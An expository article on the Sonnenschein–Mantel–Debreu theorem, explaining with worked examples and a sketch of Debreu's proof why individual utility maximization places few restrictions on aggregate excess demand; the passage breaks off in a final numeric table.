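# The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem: what individual rationality implies for aggregate behaviour

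## Individual demand and the question of what survives addition

The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu (SMD) theorem is a result in mathematical economics from the early 1970s. It belongs to general equilibrium theory, which studies how prices and trades in all the markets of an economy fit together. Roughly, even if every consumer in a population buys the best bundle of goods they can afford, their total demand can react to prices in almost any way, provided that the value of what people want to buy matches the value of what they want to sell. The assumption that every individual is rational, in the economist's sense, therefore implies very little about how total demand behaves.

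Léon Walras founded general equilibrium theory between 1874 and 1877. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, Debreu (1983) describes one of the theory's aims as explaining prices and people's actions by their interaction in markets. He credits Adam Smith with the underlying idea that many people deciding independently do not produce chaos and may even benefit society. The SMD theorem bears on how much of that order individual rationality can explain by itself.

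### The exchange economy

The theorem needs only an exchange economy, a very simple economy with no production. It has a fixed list of goods and consumers, and each consumer starts with an endowment, the bundle of goods she owns before trading. Levin (2006), in *General Equilibrium*, pictures a world about to end, where everyone will soon consume what they have but first gets one chance to trade at set prices.

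*Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium* (Debreu, 1975) defines a good, or commodity, by its physical characteristics, the date and place of its delivery, and the event on which delivery depends. An umbrella delivered tomorrow if it rains is a different good from an umbrella delivered today. This definition lets a model with a single round of trade cover time and uncertainty.

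Write p for the list of prices, one positive number per good, and p · x for the cost of a bundle x (each quantity times its price, added up). A consumer with endowment ω has income p · ω, because that is what she would get by selling everything she owns. Her budget contains every bundle x with p · x ≤ p · ω. A utility function ranks bundles by giving a higher number to a bundle she likes better, and she picks the affordable bundle with the highest number. That choice is her demand, x(p, w), where w is her income. Her excess demand is what she wants to consume minus what she has:

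z(p) = x(p, p · ω) − ω

Positive entries are goods that she wants to buy, and negative entries are goods that she wants to sell.

Three properties of z(p) follow almost at once. First, if all prices double, her income doubles too, so she can afford the same bundles as before and makes the same choice. Only relative prices matter, which means z is homogeneous of degree zero. Second, if she always prefers more to less, she spends her whole income, so p · x = p · ω and hence p · z(p) = 0, which is Walras's law. Third, if her utility function is continuous and her best bundle is always unique, a small change in prices changes her choice only a little, so z is continuous.

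The model also assumes that everyone faces the same prices, that a market exists for every good, and that nobody expects their own purchases to move a price. Levin calls these assumptions heroic and thinks it highly unlikely that any real economy meets them. They affect how far the theorem applies but don't explain why it holds. Even when an economy meets all of them, aggregate demand is only loosely constrained.

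### One consumer worked out

Suppose a consumer has the Cobb–Douglas utility function x^a y^(1−a), where x and y are the amounts she consumes of two goods and a is between 0 and 1. She owns one unit of the first good and none of the second, so her endowment is (1, 0) and her income is p₁, the price of the first good.

At her best affordable bundle, the rate at which she is willing to swap one good for the other equals the rate that the market offers, which is the price ratio. Her own rate is the ratio of the two marginal utilities, ay / ((1 − a)x). Setting it equal to p₁/p₂ gives

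p₂y = ((1 − a)/a) · p₁x

Putting this into the budget equation p₁x + p₂y = p₁ leaves p₁x/a = p₁. Her demand is therefore

x = a, y = (1 − a)p₁/p₂

and her excess demand is

z(p) = (a − 1, (1 − a)p₁/p₂)

She keeps a fraction a of her endowment, sells the rest, and spends the proceeds on the second good. With a = 1/4 and prices (2, 1), she sells three quarters of a unit for 1.5 and buys 1.5 units of the second good.

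Her excess demand has all three properties. It is continuous as long as both prices are positive. It depends on prices only through the ratio p₁/p₂, so she makes the same choice at (4, 2) as at (2, 1). The value of her excess demand is p₁(a − 1) + p₂(1 − a)p₁/p₂, which is zero.

This consumer still consumes the same amount of the first good when its price rises, which may look odd. The Slutsky equation below explains why her consumption doesn't change.

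### What rationality adds for one person

A consumer could satisfy all three properties (continuity, homogeneity and Walras's law) and still choose in a way that no utility function explains. The properties would also hold for someone who spent fixed shares of income on goods out of habit, or who followed some more unusual rule that always used up the budget. Utility maximization restricts demand further, and economists express these restrictions in two ways.

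One way to express a consumer's consistency is in terms of her choices, as Paul Samuelson did in 1938 with the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). If she chooses one bundle when she could have afforded a different one, then she chooses the second only when she cannot afford the first. Otherwise she would have ranked each above the other.

The weak axiom restricts choices only in pairs, so a consumer can satisfy it and still reveal preferences that form a cycle. In the following example, she has 2 to spend each day.

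| Day | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Price of milk | She buys one unit of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | tea |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | coffee |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | milk |

On day 1 she chooses tea when she could afford coffee, on day 2 she chooses coffee when she could afford milk, and on day 3 she chooses milk when she could afford tea. No pair of days violates the weak axiom. On day 2, for instance, tea costs 3 and she can't afford it, so choosing coffee doesn't contradict her choice on day 1. Yet no ranking can put tea above coffee, coffee above milk and milk above tea.

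Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom (SARP) of 1950 rules out such circles of any length. According to the encyclopedia article *Revealed Preference*, a demand function satisfies the strong axiom exactly when some preference ordering accounts for it, and with a continuity condition a utility function exists too. So the strong axiom captures everything that utility maximization implies about one person's choices. Samuelson and Houthakker assumed an observer who knows the entire demand function. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain how Sydney Afriat extended the idea in 1967 to a finite list of observed prices and purchases. A utility function can account for such a list exactly when the list satisfies a condition slightly weaker than the strong axiom.

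The other way uses calculus. When the price of good k goes up, two things happen to a consumer with a fixed money income. Good k becomes dearer relative to other goods, and she becomes poorer in effect, because her money buys less. The Slutsky equation separates the two:

∂xⱼ/∂pₖ = sⱼₖ − xₖ · ∂xⱼ/∂w

The term sⱼₖ is the substitution effect, which is how her demand for good j would change as the price of good k rises if she received just enough extra money to stay at her old level of utility. The second term is the income effect. A one-cent rise in the price of k costs her one cent for each unit she was going to buy, so her loss is proportional to xₖ, and ∂xⱼ/∂w measures how her demand for j responds to a change in income.

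The derivation in *Lecture 11*, a set of notes on consumer theory, takes only a few lines. Let e(p, u) be the least money that achieves utility u at prices p, and let h(p, u) be the bundle that achieves it at that cost. A consumer with exactly that much money buys exactly that bundle, so x(p, e(p, u)) = h(p, u). Differentiating both sides with respect to pₖ gives

∂xⱼ/∂pₖ + (∂xⱼ/∂w)(∂e/∂pₖ) = ∂hⱼ/∂pₖ

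The right-hand side is sⱼₖ. The derivative ∂e/∂pₖ is the quantity of good k in the bundle. If she buys ten bottles of beer and the price per bottle rises by a cent, staying equally well off costs ten cents more. She may also rearrange her purchases, but for a tiny price change the saving is negligible. Moving the income term to the other side gives the equation.

The substitution effects form a square matrix, called the substitution matrix, with one row and one column per good. If the consumer maximizes utility, this matrix is symmetric and negative semidefinite. Both properties follow from the cost function e(p, u). Its first derivatives with respect to prices are the quantities she buys, so its second derivatives are the entries of the matrix.

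- Symmetry holds because the order in which one takes second derivatives makes no difference. *Lecture 11* gives the surprising consequence that the compensated change in demand for butter when beer gets dearer equals the compensated change in demand for beer when butter gets dearer. Nothing about butter or beer suggests this. It holds because both numbers come from one and the same cost function.
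- Negative semidefiniteness holds because the consumer can always respond to new prices by sticking to her old bundle. If she did, her costs would change in a straight line with prices. Rearranging her purchases can only save her money compared with that, so the true cost curve bends downwards, away from the line. In terms of demand, compensated purchases never move, on balance, in the same direction as prices.

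For smooth demand functions, the weak axiom of revealed preference implies that the substitution matrix is negative semidefinite, but not that it is symmetric. The strong axiom implies both. Conversely, a smooth demand function results from maximizing some utility function if it is homogeneous of degree zero, spends the whole budget and has a symmetric, negative semidefinite substitution matrix.

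Unlike the substitution effect, the income effect can have either sign. For a good that people buy less of as they get richer, it works against the substitution effect, and if it is strong enough, a higher price leads to higher consumption. *Lecture 11* mentions an experiment by Jensen and Miller, published in 2008, that found this for rice and wheat in two Chinese provinces. Therefore, even for one person, utility maximization does not imply the law of demand, by which prices and quantities move in opposite directions.

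In an exchange economy the income effect has a further twist, because prices determine income as well as costs. Border (2020), in *Duality Approach to Demand Properties*, works out the case of a consumer whose income is the value of her endowment. A rise in pₖ then brings in an extra ωₖ of income per unit of the price rise, and the two income terms combine into

∂zⱼ/∂pₖ = sⱼₖ − zₖ · ∂xⱼ/∂w

The income effect now depends on zₖ, her net purchase of good k. A rise in the good's price makes a net buyer worse off and a net seller better off. If she already owns exactly the bundle she wants to consume, there is no income effect, and her response is pure substitution.

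The consumer with endowment (1, 0) sells the first good. When p₁ rises, the substitution effect on her demand for that good is −a(1 − a)/p₁. Her net purchase is −(1 − a) and her income response is a/p₁, so the income effect is +a(1 − a)/p₁. The two effects cancel, so her consumption stays at a.

### Adding consumers together

Now let there be many consumers, and write zⁱ(p) for the excess demand of consumer i. Aggregate excess demand is the sum over everybody:

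Z(p) = z¹(p) + z²(p) + … 

A competitive equilibrium is a price vector p at which Z(p) = 0. At those prices, the total amount of each good that people want to sell equals the total amount that people want to buy, so everyone can carry out the trades they want. Levin and many others call it a Walrasian equilibrium.

A second consumer turns the example into a small economy. He owns one unit of the second good and none of the first, and his utility is x^b y^(1−b). By the same reasoning he spends a share b of his income p₂ on the first good, so his excess demand is (bp₂/p₁, −b). The totals are

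Z₁ = bp₂/p₁ − (1 − a), Z₂ = (1 − a)p₁/p₂ − b

Both excess demands are zero when p₁/p₂ = b/(1 − a). With a = 1/4 and b = 1/2, prices of (2, 3) clear both markets. She sells him three quarters of a unit of the first good in exchange for half a unit of the second. At prices of (2, 1), there is a surplus of half a unit of the first good and a shortage of one unit of the second, each worth 1.

Walras imagined that an economy could find its equilibrium by tâtonnement (French for "groping"). In this process, an auctioneer calls out prices, hears what everybody would buy and sell, then raises the price of each good in excess demand and lowers the price of each good in excess supply. Levin writes the rule as p(t + 1) = p(t) + αZ(p(t)), where Z is excess demand and α is a small positive number. Nobody trades until the offers and demands balance, as HET Website's *Walrasian Pure Exchange* explains.

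Equilibrium prices and the path of tâtonnement depend on consumers only through aggregate excess demand, Z. So it matters which properties of individual excess demand carry over to Z.

The three basic ones pass to the sum immediately. A finite sum of continuous functions is continuous. If multiplying all prices by the same number leaves every zⁱ unchanged, it leaves the total unchanged. And since p · zⁱ(p) = 0 for each consumer,

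p · Z(p) = p · z¹(p) + p · z²(p) + … = 0

Walras's law implies that if every market but one clears, the last one clears as well. This is why solving Z₁ = 0 in the example was enough to ensure that Z₂ = 0.

Nobody can sell more than they own, so no component of Z can fall below minus the total endowment of that good. Under suitable assumptions (Levin's include that everyone owns a little of every good), excess demand for some good also grows without limit as some prices fall towards zero while others do not. Together with the three basic properties, these facts guarantee that an equilibrium exists. With two goods, we can fix p₂ = 1 and vary p₁. Excess demand for the first good is positive when p₁ is very low and negative when p₁ is very high, and since it is continuous, it must be zero at some price in between.

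The other implications of rationality are harder to carry over from individual to aggregate demand. The weak and strong axioms concern one consumer's ranking of bundles, and a group can violate the weak axiom even when every member obeys it. The Slutsky equation shows why. When we sum it over consumers, the substitution matrices add up to a matrix that is also symmetric and negative semidefinite. But the income terms multiply each person's net trade by that person's response to income, and both can differ between consumers. Price changes affect Z through both sets of terms, so Z need not keep the regularity of the substitution effects.

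Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, asked which functions can arise from adding up the choices of individual utility maximizers. In his Nobel lecture, Debreu asks whether, for any function of prices that is continuous and satisfies Walras's law, there is a population of utility maximizers, with suitable preferences and endowments, whose excess demands add up to it. He fixes the overall scale of prices in advance, so he does not need to mention homogeneity separately.

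## Why a group of consistent consumers can be inconsistent

Two consumers and two sets of prices are enough for a group to violate the weak axiom. Anna and Ben each have an income of 4 to spend on apples and pears. In each pair of numbers below, apples come first.

| | At prices (2, 1) | At prices (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna buys | (2, 0) | (1.6, 1.2) |
| Ben buys | (1.2, 1.6) | (0, 2) |
| Together they buy | (3.2, 1.6) | (1.6, 3.2) |

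Each of the four individual bundles costs 4, and Anna's choices satisfy the weak axiom. At prices (1, 2) she chose (1.6, 1.2), though she could have bought her old bundle of two apples for 2. That would contradict her choice at prices (2, 1) only if she could have afforded (1.6, 1.2) then, but it would have cost 2 × 1.6 + 1.2 = 4.4. Ben's choices are the same as Anna's with the fruits swapped, so they also satisfy the axiom. At prices (2, 1) he chose (1.2, 1.6), though he could have bought two pears for 2. At prices (1, 2) he couldn't afford (1.2, 1.6), because it would have cost 4.4.

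If we treat the pair as one buyer with an income of 8, that buyer chooses (3.2, 1.6) at prices (2, 1), although (1.6, 3.2) would cost only 6.4. At prices (1, 2) the buyer chooses (1.6, 3.2), although (3.2, 1.6) would also cost only 6.4. The group picks each total when it could have had the other with 1.6 to spare, so it violates the weak axiom. No utility function that ranks more above less can account for these totals.

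Utility functions can account for Anna and Ben separately. The tea, coffee and milk example showed that the weak axiom isn't always enough for this, but with two observations it is, because a longer circle of preferences needs at least three bundles. One function that fits Anna, with x apples and y pears, is

u(x, y) = min(20x + 10y − 40, x + 2y − 1)

At prices (2, 1) she can afford only bundles with 2x + y ≤ 4, so the first expression is at most 0, and (2, 0) gives her 0. At prices (1, 2) she can afford only bundles with x + 2y ≤ 4, so the second expression is at most 3, and (1.6, 1.2) gives her 3. Some other bundles do equally well, but rounding her indifference curves slightly would break the ties. Swapping x and y gives a function for Ben.

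### Where the inconsistency comes from

If prices move from (2, 1) to (1, 2), the group can still afford its old total, but Ben can't afford his old bundle, which now costs 4.4. Anna's old bundle costs 2, so she has 2 left over. The group's surplus of 1.6 is Anna's gain of 2 minus Ben's loss of 0.4. Anna spends her gain on pears, although they have become more expensive, and Ben gives up apples, although they have become cheaper. If prices move back, Ben gains and Anna loses.

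The weak axiom compares what a buyer chose with what the buyer could have chosen. Applying it to a group's total purchases assumes that the members would share their money in whatever way was needed to buy a different total. But Anna and Ben each spend their own income, so the group's budget doesn't describe the options either of them had.

Anna's response is entirely an income effect. If she had only 2 to spend at prices (1, 2), she would still buy two apples, because she could already have afforded every other bundle within that budget at the old prices. The extra 2 moves her from (2, 0) to (1.6, 1.2), so she buys fewer apples when she is richer. That is slightly odd, but the group can violate the weak axiom without it. Suppose instead that Anna always buys two apples first and spends the rest on pears, while Ben buys two pears first and spends the rest on apples. At prices (2, 1), Anna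 buys (2, 0) and Ben buys (1, 2), for a total of (3, 2). At prices (1, 2), Anna buys (2, 1) and Ben buys (0, 2), for a total of (2, 3). The group still violates the weak axiom, because it has 8 to spend and each total costs only 7 at the other prices.

The inconsistency does not depend on inequality either. If Anna and Ben each start with 4/3 apples and 4/3 pears, each endowment is worth 4 at both sets of prices, so the original example also fits an exchange economy with identical endowments.

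Kirman's *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) uses this kind of reversal to argue that individual maximization doesn't produce collective rationality, and concludes that there is "simply no direct relation between individual and collective behavior". This is slightly overstated, because continuity, homogeneity and Walras's law all carry over to the group, as does the law of demand when incomes are fixed. Quah's *The Aggregate Weak Axiom in a Financial Economy through Dominant Substitution Effects* contrasts the law of demand with the weak and strong axioms, which generally aren't preserved when individual demands are added together.

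Under the law of demand, (p' − p) · (x(p') − x(p)) is never positive. Everyone faces the same price change, so adding this inequality over consumers gives the same inequality for their total demand. The weak axiom can't be added up in this way because it applies only if the old bundle is affordable at the new prices, and the group can meet that condition when one of its members doesn't.

At least one of the two must therefore break the law of demand, since otherwise their total would obey it, and in fact both do. When prices move from (2, 1) to (1, 2), Anna's purchases change by (−0.4, 1.2) and Ben's by (−1.2, 0.4). Multiplying each by the price change (−1, 1) gives +1.6 for both. This is consistent with utility maximization because the price change also alters what their money can buy.

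### The aggregate Slutsky equation

For small price changes, the Slutsky equation separates these effects exactly. Let mⁱ list how consumer i's purchases of each good respond to one more unit of income, let zⁱ be her net trade (her excess demand), and let Sⁱ be her substitution matrix. Her excess demand responds to prices by Sⁱ − mⁱ(zⁱ)ᵀ, where mⁱ(zⁱ)ᵀ is the matrix with mⱼⁱ zₖⁱ in row j and column k. Adding over consumers gives

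∂Z/∂p = Σ Sⁱ − Σ mⁱ(zⁱ)ᵀ

Brighi and John (2005), in *A Hypothesis Guaranteeing the Weak Weak Axiom*, start from the same equation, with averages in place of sums.

To find the sign of each part, take a small price change v, which lists how much each price moves. The quantity v · (∂Z/∂p)v is positive if total purchases move, on balance, in the same direction as prices. It splits into

v · (∂Z/∂p)v = Σ v · Sⁱv − Σ (v · mⁱ)(v · zⁱ)

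The first sum is never positive, because every Sⁱ is negative semidefinite.

The second sum can be positive or negative. The factor v · zⁱ is the extra cost of consumer i's net trade at the new prices, so it measures how much poorer the price change makes her. The factor v · mⁱ is positive if she tends to spend extra income on goods that have become more expensive. If the consumers who lose from the change are the ones with this tendency, they buy less of those goods and the income effects reinforce substitution, but if the consumers who gain are the ones with it, they buy more and the income effects work against substitution.

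A single consumer can't violate the weak axiom in this way. For small changes, the axiom restricts her response only when v · z = 0, which means she can still just afford her old trade. She is then neither richer nor poorer, so the income term is zero and only substitution remains. For a group, the corresponding condition is v · Z = 0, which means only that the members' gains and losses add up to zero. Brighi and John call such a price change redistributive, because it works roughly like taxing some people and paying the money to others. The members' income terms add up to zero only if each one is zero or they happen to cancel.

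With n goods, the price changes that leave one consumer neither richer nor poorer form a space of n − 1 dimensions. Each additional consumer whose net trade isn't a combination of the others' removes one dimension. With n − 1 such consumers in total, the only changes left multiply all prices by the same factor, which doesn't affect demand. Every change in relative prices then makes somebody richer or poorer.

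### Buyers, sellers and the covariance

At a competitive equilibrium, net trades add up to zero, so every price change is redistributive. This gives the income term a simple interpretation. Let m̄ be the average income response in the population. Then

Σ mⁱ(zⁱ)ᵀ = Σ (mⁱ − m̄)(zⁱ)ᵀ + m̄Zᵀ

and the last term is zero because Z = 0. What remains is the number of consumers times the covariance between income responses and net trades. Its entry for goods j and k is positive if the people who buy good k on the market tend to be the people who spend more of any extra income on good j. Wang (2026), in *Equilibrium Stability and Uniqueness with a Large Number of Commodities*, uses the same step, subtracting the average response with the help of market clearing, to keep income effects under control.

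If all the mⁱ are equal, every difference mⁱ − m̄ is zero and the whole income term disappears. The price change still moves money from some people to others, but those who receive it add exactly what those who lose it give up. (Equal income responses are also the condition under which a representative agent can stand in for the population.)

For a single good, the covariance depends on how its buyers compare with its sellers. When the price of apples rises, buyers lose as much money as sellers gain, because at equilibrium the number bought equals the number sold. If the buyers would have spent more of that money on apples than the sellers do, income effects reduce total demand for apples, adding to the substitution effect. If the sellers spend more of it on apples, income effects raise demand instead.

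An example from Brighi and John isolates this effect, because its consumers never substitute one good for the other. One of them, here called Carla, always eats two apples with each pear. The other, Dan, always eats one apple with every two pears. In the original example, Carla owns 10 pears and Dan owns 10 apples. Both markets clear when each good has a price of 1, and they still do if Carla and Dan swap endowments. The table gives the demand for apples before and after the swap.

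| Who owns the 10 apples | Demand at prices (1, 1) | Demand at prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | Carla 6.67 + Dan 3.33 = 10 | Carla 4 + Dan 5 = 9 |
| Carla | Carla 6.67 + Dan 3.33 = 10 | Carla 8 + Dan 2.5 = 10.5 |

Preferences, total endowments and equilibrium prices are the same in both rows. A higher apple price lowers demand for apples when Dan owns them, as one would expect, but doubling the price raises demand when Carla owns them.

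The formula gives the same answer for small changes. At prices (1, 1), Carla spends each extra unit of income on 2/3 of an apple and 1/3 of a pear, while Dan buys 1/3 of an apple and 2/3 of a pear. If Carla owns the apples, she sells 10/3 of them to Dan, so a small increase in the apple price transfers 10/3 times the increase from Dan to Carla. Each unit transferred raises total demand for apples by 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so ∂Z₁/∂p₁ = 10/9. With the original endowments, Carla buys 20/3 apples from Dan, so the transfer goes from Carla to Dan and ∂Z₁/∂p₁ = −20/9.

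Even when income effects push demand for a good up as its price rises, substitution effects can outweigh them. For the two Cobb–Douglas consumers in the previous section, demand for the first good falls as its price rises, whatever their tastes. With a = 3/4 and b = 1/4, the seller likes the good more, and at the equilibrium prices (1, 1) the income effects raise ∂Z₁/∂p₁ by 1/8. But the substitution effects lower it by 3/8, so it is still negative. In Carla and Dan's economy, demand for a good can rise with its price because there are no substitution effects to outweigh the income effects.

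The covariance plausibly has the helpful sign, because people tend to buy the goods they like and often spend extra income on them too. Wang describes an economy in which everyone has the same endowment, but half of the consumers prefer goods delivered on odd dates and half prefer those delivered on even dates. If odd-dated goods rise in price and even-dated goods fall, the two groups' income effects add up instead of cancelling, and they remain comparable in size to the substitution effects however many goods there are. They also work in the same direction as the substitution effects, because each group is a net buyer of the goods it prefers.

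This reasoning can fail in two ways. First, people may own a lot of the goods they like, as Carla does when she owns the apples. A village that grows rice, sells part of the crop and spends much of any extra income on rice would be in her position. Kirman points out that when people's holdings are concentrated in certain goods, price changes shift incomes strongly and can produce several unstable equilibria. Second, people may spend extra income on different goods from the ones they already buy, in which case equal endowments don't help. At prices (2, 1), for example, Anna eats only apples but spends additional income on pears.

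Some distributions of tastes and endowments do guarantee the right sign. In *Dispersed Excess Demands, the Weak Axiom and Uniqueness of Equilibrium*, Jerison proposes one such condition, that consumers' excess demands spread apart on average as they become wealthier. But this is an assumption about how consumers differ from one another. Utility maximization restricts each person's choices separately, and it is equally consistent with Carla or Dan owning the apples.

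## The theorem and its proof

In Carla and Dan's economy, total demand for a good can rise with its price, though people expect it to fall. The SMD theorem shows more generally that continuity, homogeneity and Walras's law are the only properties that total excess demand must have, as long as no price gets too close to zero.

### From one consumer to many

The theorem grew out of an older problem about individuals, called the integrability problem. Given what a consumer buys at every combination of prices and income, the problem is to determine whether some utility function would lead her to buy exactly that, and whether it can be recovered. The name comes from calculus, because the prices at which she buys a bundle give the slope of her indifference surface there, and recovering the surface from its slopes requires integration. Giovanni Battista Antonelli took up the problem in 1886, and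 Samuelson, Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa later worked on it. For smooth demand functions, the answer depends on whether the substitution matrix is symmetric and negative semidefinite.

Hands (2012), in *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes*, argues that the SMD results followed naturally from the work on integrability, since they answer the same question for a sum of individual excess demands. But economists regarded the integrability results as a success and the SMD results as bad news, because the integrability results gave the hypothesis of utility maximization definite content, in the form of a short list of conditions that one person's demand might fail to meet. The SMD results showed that almost all of that content disappears when individual excess demands are summed.

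### The papers of 1972 to 1974

Sonnenschein proved two partial results in 1972. The first concerns a single good. Given any polynomial function of relative prices, there is an economy whose excess demand for that good equals the polynomial throughout some region of prices. The second covers all goods, but only at one price vector. Write down any list of excess demands, together with the rate at which each of them changes with each price. Some economy has exactly these values at that point if and only if they agree with Walras's law. Differentiating p · Z(p) = 0 with respect to pₖ shows what this requires of the rates of change:

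Zₖ + Σⱼ pⱼ · ∂Zⱼ/∂pₖ = 0

Homogeneity adds a similar condition. Neither condition requires symmetry or restricts the sign of a good's response to its own price. So at any single point, the substitution and income effects described in the previous section can add up to almost any pattern.

The title of Sonnenschein's 1973 paper, *Do Walras' Identity and Continuity Characterize the Class of Community Excess Demand Functions?*, states the general question. Tohmé (2006), in *Rolf Mantel and the Computability of General Equilibria*, reports that Sonnenschein conjectured that the answer was yes and supported the conjecture by splitting polynomial functions into the excess demands of individual maximizers. The number of consumers he needed depended on the degree of the polynomial, which made it hard to extend the argument to continuous functions in general. Polynomials can approximate any continuous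 function on a closed and bounded set of prices as closely as one likes, but better approximations usually need higher degrees, so the number of consumers would keep changing, and perhaps growing, with each improvement.

Rolf Mantel, an Argentinian economist, came to the problem through his work on computing. His 1965 Yale thesis contained a method for calculating equilibrium prices by successive approximation. In 1971 Argentina's National Council of Development hired him to prepare a planning model, but a coup soon ended the project. According to Tohmé, this work left Mantel wondering how little information one needs to compute an equilibrium.

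Mantel also knew a 1962 result of Uzawa's about Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous map of a solid ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. Economists had used fixed-point theorems to prove that equilibria exist. Uzawa conversely derived Brouwer's theorem from the existence of equilibrium. But he allowed excess demand to be any continuous function satisfying homogeneity and Walras's law, and when Mantel was writing his thesis it was unclear whether maximizing consumers could generate all such functions.

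Mantel's 1974 theorem applies to prices between ε and 1/ε, where ε is any small positive number. The function must be continuous and homogeneous and satisfy Walras's law. It must also have continuous derivatives and limited curvature, so that a straight-line extrapolation from any price vector overshoots the function by at most a constant times the squared distance. With n goods, at most 2n consumers are then needed to generate it. Mantel started with n consumers whose utility functions resemble Cobb–Douglas functions and subtracted their total excess demand from the function he wanted. He then showed that n more consumers, who also satisfy the strong axiom, could generate the remainder.

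Later the same year, in *Excess demand functions*, Debreu (1974) dropped the conditions on derivatives and reduced the number of consumers to n. Mantel thought this completed Uzawa's argument. He had hoped to compute equilibria without fixed points but concluded that no general method could avoid them.

### What Debreu's version states

Since only relative prices matter, we can divide every price vector by its length, so that p₁² + … + pₙ² = 1. With two goods, these price vectors form a quarter of a circle. Let Sε be the set of such vectors in which every price is at least ε, with ε small enough for the set to contain more than one vector.

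If f is any continuous function that assigns to each p in Sε a list of n numbers with p · f(p) = 0, then there are n consumers with fixed endowments whose excess demands add up to f(p) at every p in Sε. Each consumer's preferences are continuous, monotone (more of every good is better) and strictly convex (a mixture of two different, equally good bundles is better than either).

ε and f are fixed before the consumers are chosen, so a different function or a smaller ε may require different consumers.

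In *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, Debreu describes excess demand as a vector field, with an arrow attached to each price vector. Walras's law makes each arrow perpendicular to its price vector p, and therefore tangent to the unit sphere. By the theorem, any continuous field of such arrows over Sε is the excess demand of some economy. The arrows need not point towards an equilibrium, and f need not be differentiable.

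### A consumer who wants one good for nothing

The proof starts with a simple kind of consumer. Let eᵢ be the list with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. As a net trade, it means getting one unit of good i and giving up nothing. Consumer i would like this trade best, but it costs pᵢ, and an affordable net trade costs zero or less. She therefore settles for the affordable trade closest to eᵢ, measuring distance in the ordinary geometric way. Her choice is

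zⁱ(p) = eᵢ − pᵢp

where pᵢp is the price vector multiplied by the number pᵢ. The trade costs pᵢ − pᵢ(p · p), which is zero because p has length 1.

To see that no affordable trade is closer to eᵢ, let y be any trade with p · y ≤ 0. Then p · (eᵢ − y) is at least pᵢ. Since p has length 1, the length of eᵢ − y is at least its dot product with p, so y is at least pᵢ away from eᵢ. The distance equals pᵢ only if eᵢ − y = pᵢp, which makes y the trade she chose. So her choice maximizes a utility function, minus the distance to eᵢ, over the trades she can afford.

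At prices (0.6, 0.8), the consumer who wants the first good chooses (1 − 0.36, −0.48) = (0.64, −0.48). She buys 0.64 units for 0.384 and pays by selling 0.48 units of the second good. In general, consumer i buys 1 − pᵢ² units of good i and sells pᵢpⱼ units of every other good j. This leaves her a distance pᵢ from her ideal, so the cheaper good i is relative to the other goods, the better off she is.

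### Changing the size of her trades

These consumers are too simple to reproduce an arbitrary function, so the proof multiplies their trades by a positive number b(p) that can vary with the price vector p. Consumer i now makes the trade b(p)zⁱ(p). She trades the same goods in the same proportions as before, but perhaps ten times as much at some prices and half as much at others. Her choices still satisfy the strong axiom.

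Start with the original trades and take two different price vectors p and q. At prices p, the trade she chooses at q would cost

p · zⁱ(q) = pᵢ − qᵢ(p · q)

If she can afford her trade at q when prices are p, its cost is zero or less, so pᵢ ≤ qᵢ(p · q). The dot product of two different vectors of length 1 is less than 1, so pᵢ < qᵢ. The price of good i is therefore lower in p than in q whenever she chooses her trade at p although she could have afforded her trade at q. In a cycle of such choices, the price of good i would have to rise at every step and still return to where it started, which is impossible.

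We now replace zⁱ(q) by b(q)zⁱ(q), where b(q) is positive. This multiplies the trade's cost at prices p by b(q), which doesn't change the cost's sign, so she can afford the new trade exactly when she could afford the old one. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

*Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (Castro and Gothen, 2025) states the principle for any utility maximizer, with a multiplier between two positive constants. But if a consumer made the same trade at two different relative prices, scaling it by different amounts would make her choices inconsistent, because she could afford both scaled trades at both prices. The inequality pᵢ < qᵢ rules this out for the consumers in the proof. *Individual Excess Demands* (Chiappori and Ekeland) rules it out for smooth, well-behaved utility functions.

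Scaling works because a net trade must have a total cost of zero, and doubling the trade leaves that cost at zero. By contrast, a shopper with a fixed money income cannot double everything she buys without exceeding her budget. This helps explain why economists settled the question for excess demand within a few months, while the corresponding question for ordinary demand stayed open for twenty-five years, a difference that Chiappori and Ekeland (1999) point out in *Aggregation and Market Demand*.

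### Matching the target

Only the multipliers remain to be chosen. For a target function f, let consumer i's multiplier be

bᵢ(p) = fᵢ(p) + θpᵢ

where θ is a constant, the same for everyone. Write b for the list of multipliers, so that b = f + θp. The consumers' trades add up to

Σ bᵢ(eᵢ − pᵢp) = b − (b · p)p

Walras's law gives p · f = 0, and p · p = 1, so b · p = θ. The total is therefore f + θp − θp = f. If f violated Walras's law, the same sum would give f − (p · f)p, the component of f orthogonal to p.

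A large enough constant θ makes every multiplier positive without changing the total. It adds θpᵢ(eᵢ − pᵢp) to each consumer's trade, and these terms sum to zero across the population. Without θ, the multiplier would be fᵢ, which can be negative. A consumer with a negative multiplier would sell the good she wants and buy the others, and no utility function of the kind in the theorem would explain this for all n consumers at once.

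Because f is continuous and Sε is closed and bounded, no component of f exceeds some number M in absolute value. Every price is at least ε, so θpᵢ is at least θε. If θ is larger than M/ε, all the multipliers are therefore positive at every price vector in Sε. Without the lower bound on prices, however large θ was, pᵢ could be too small for θpᵢ to outweigh a negative fᵢ.

The last step is to make sure that no consumer sells more than she owns. Consumer i's sales of good j are bᵢ(p)pᵢpⱼ. The multiplier bᵢ(p) is at most M + θ, and the product of two prices is at most 1/2, so an endowment of M + θ units of every good is more than enough. The same endowment works for all n consumers, so like the example of Anna and Ben, the theorem doesn't depend on inequality in what people own.

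### The decomposition in numbers

A two-good example illustrates the decomposition. Suppose the target is (−0.4, 0.3) at prices (0.6, 0.8) and (0.3, −0.4) at prices (0.8, 0.6). Both target vectors satisfy Walras's law, and θ = 1 is large enough for both.

| | Prices (0.6, 0.8) | Prices (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | (−0.4, 0.3) | (0.3, −0.4) |
| Multipliers b₁ and b₂ | 0.2 and 1.1 | 1.1 and 0.2 |
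| Consumer 1's trade | (0.128, −0.096) | (0.396, −0.528) |
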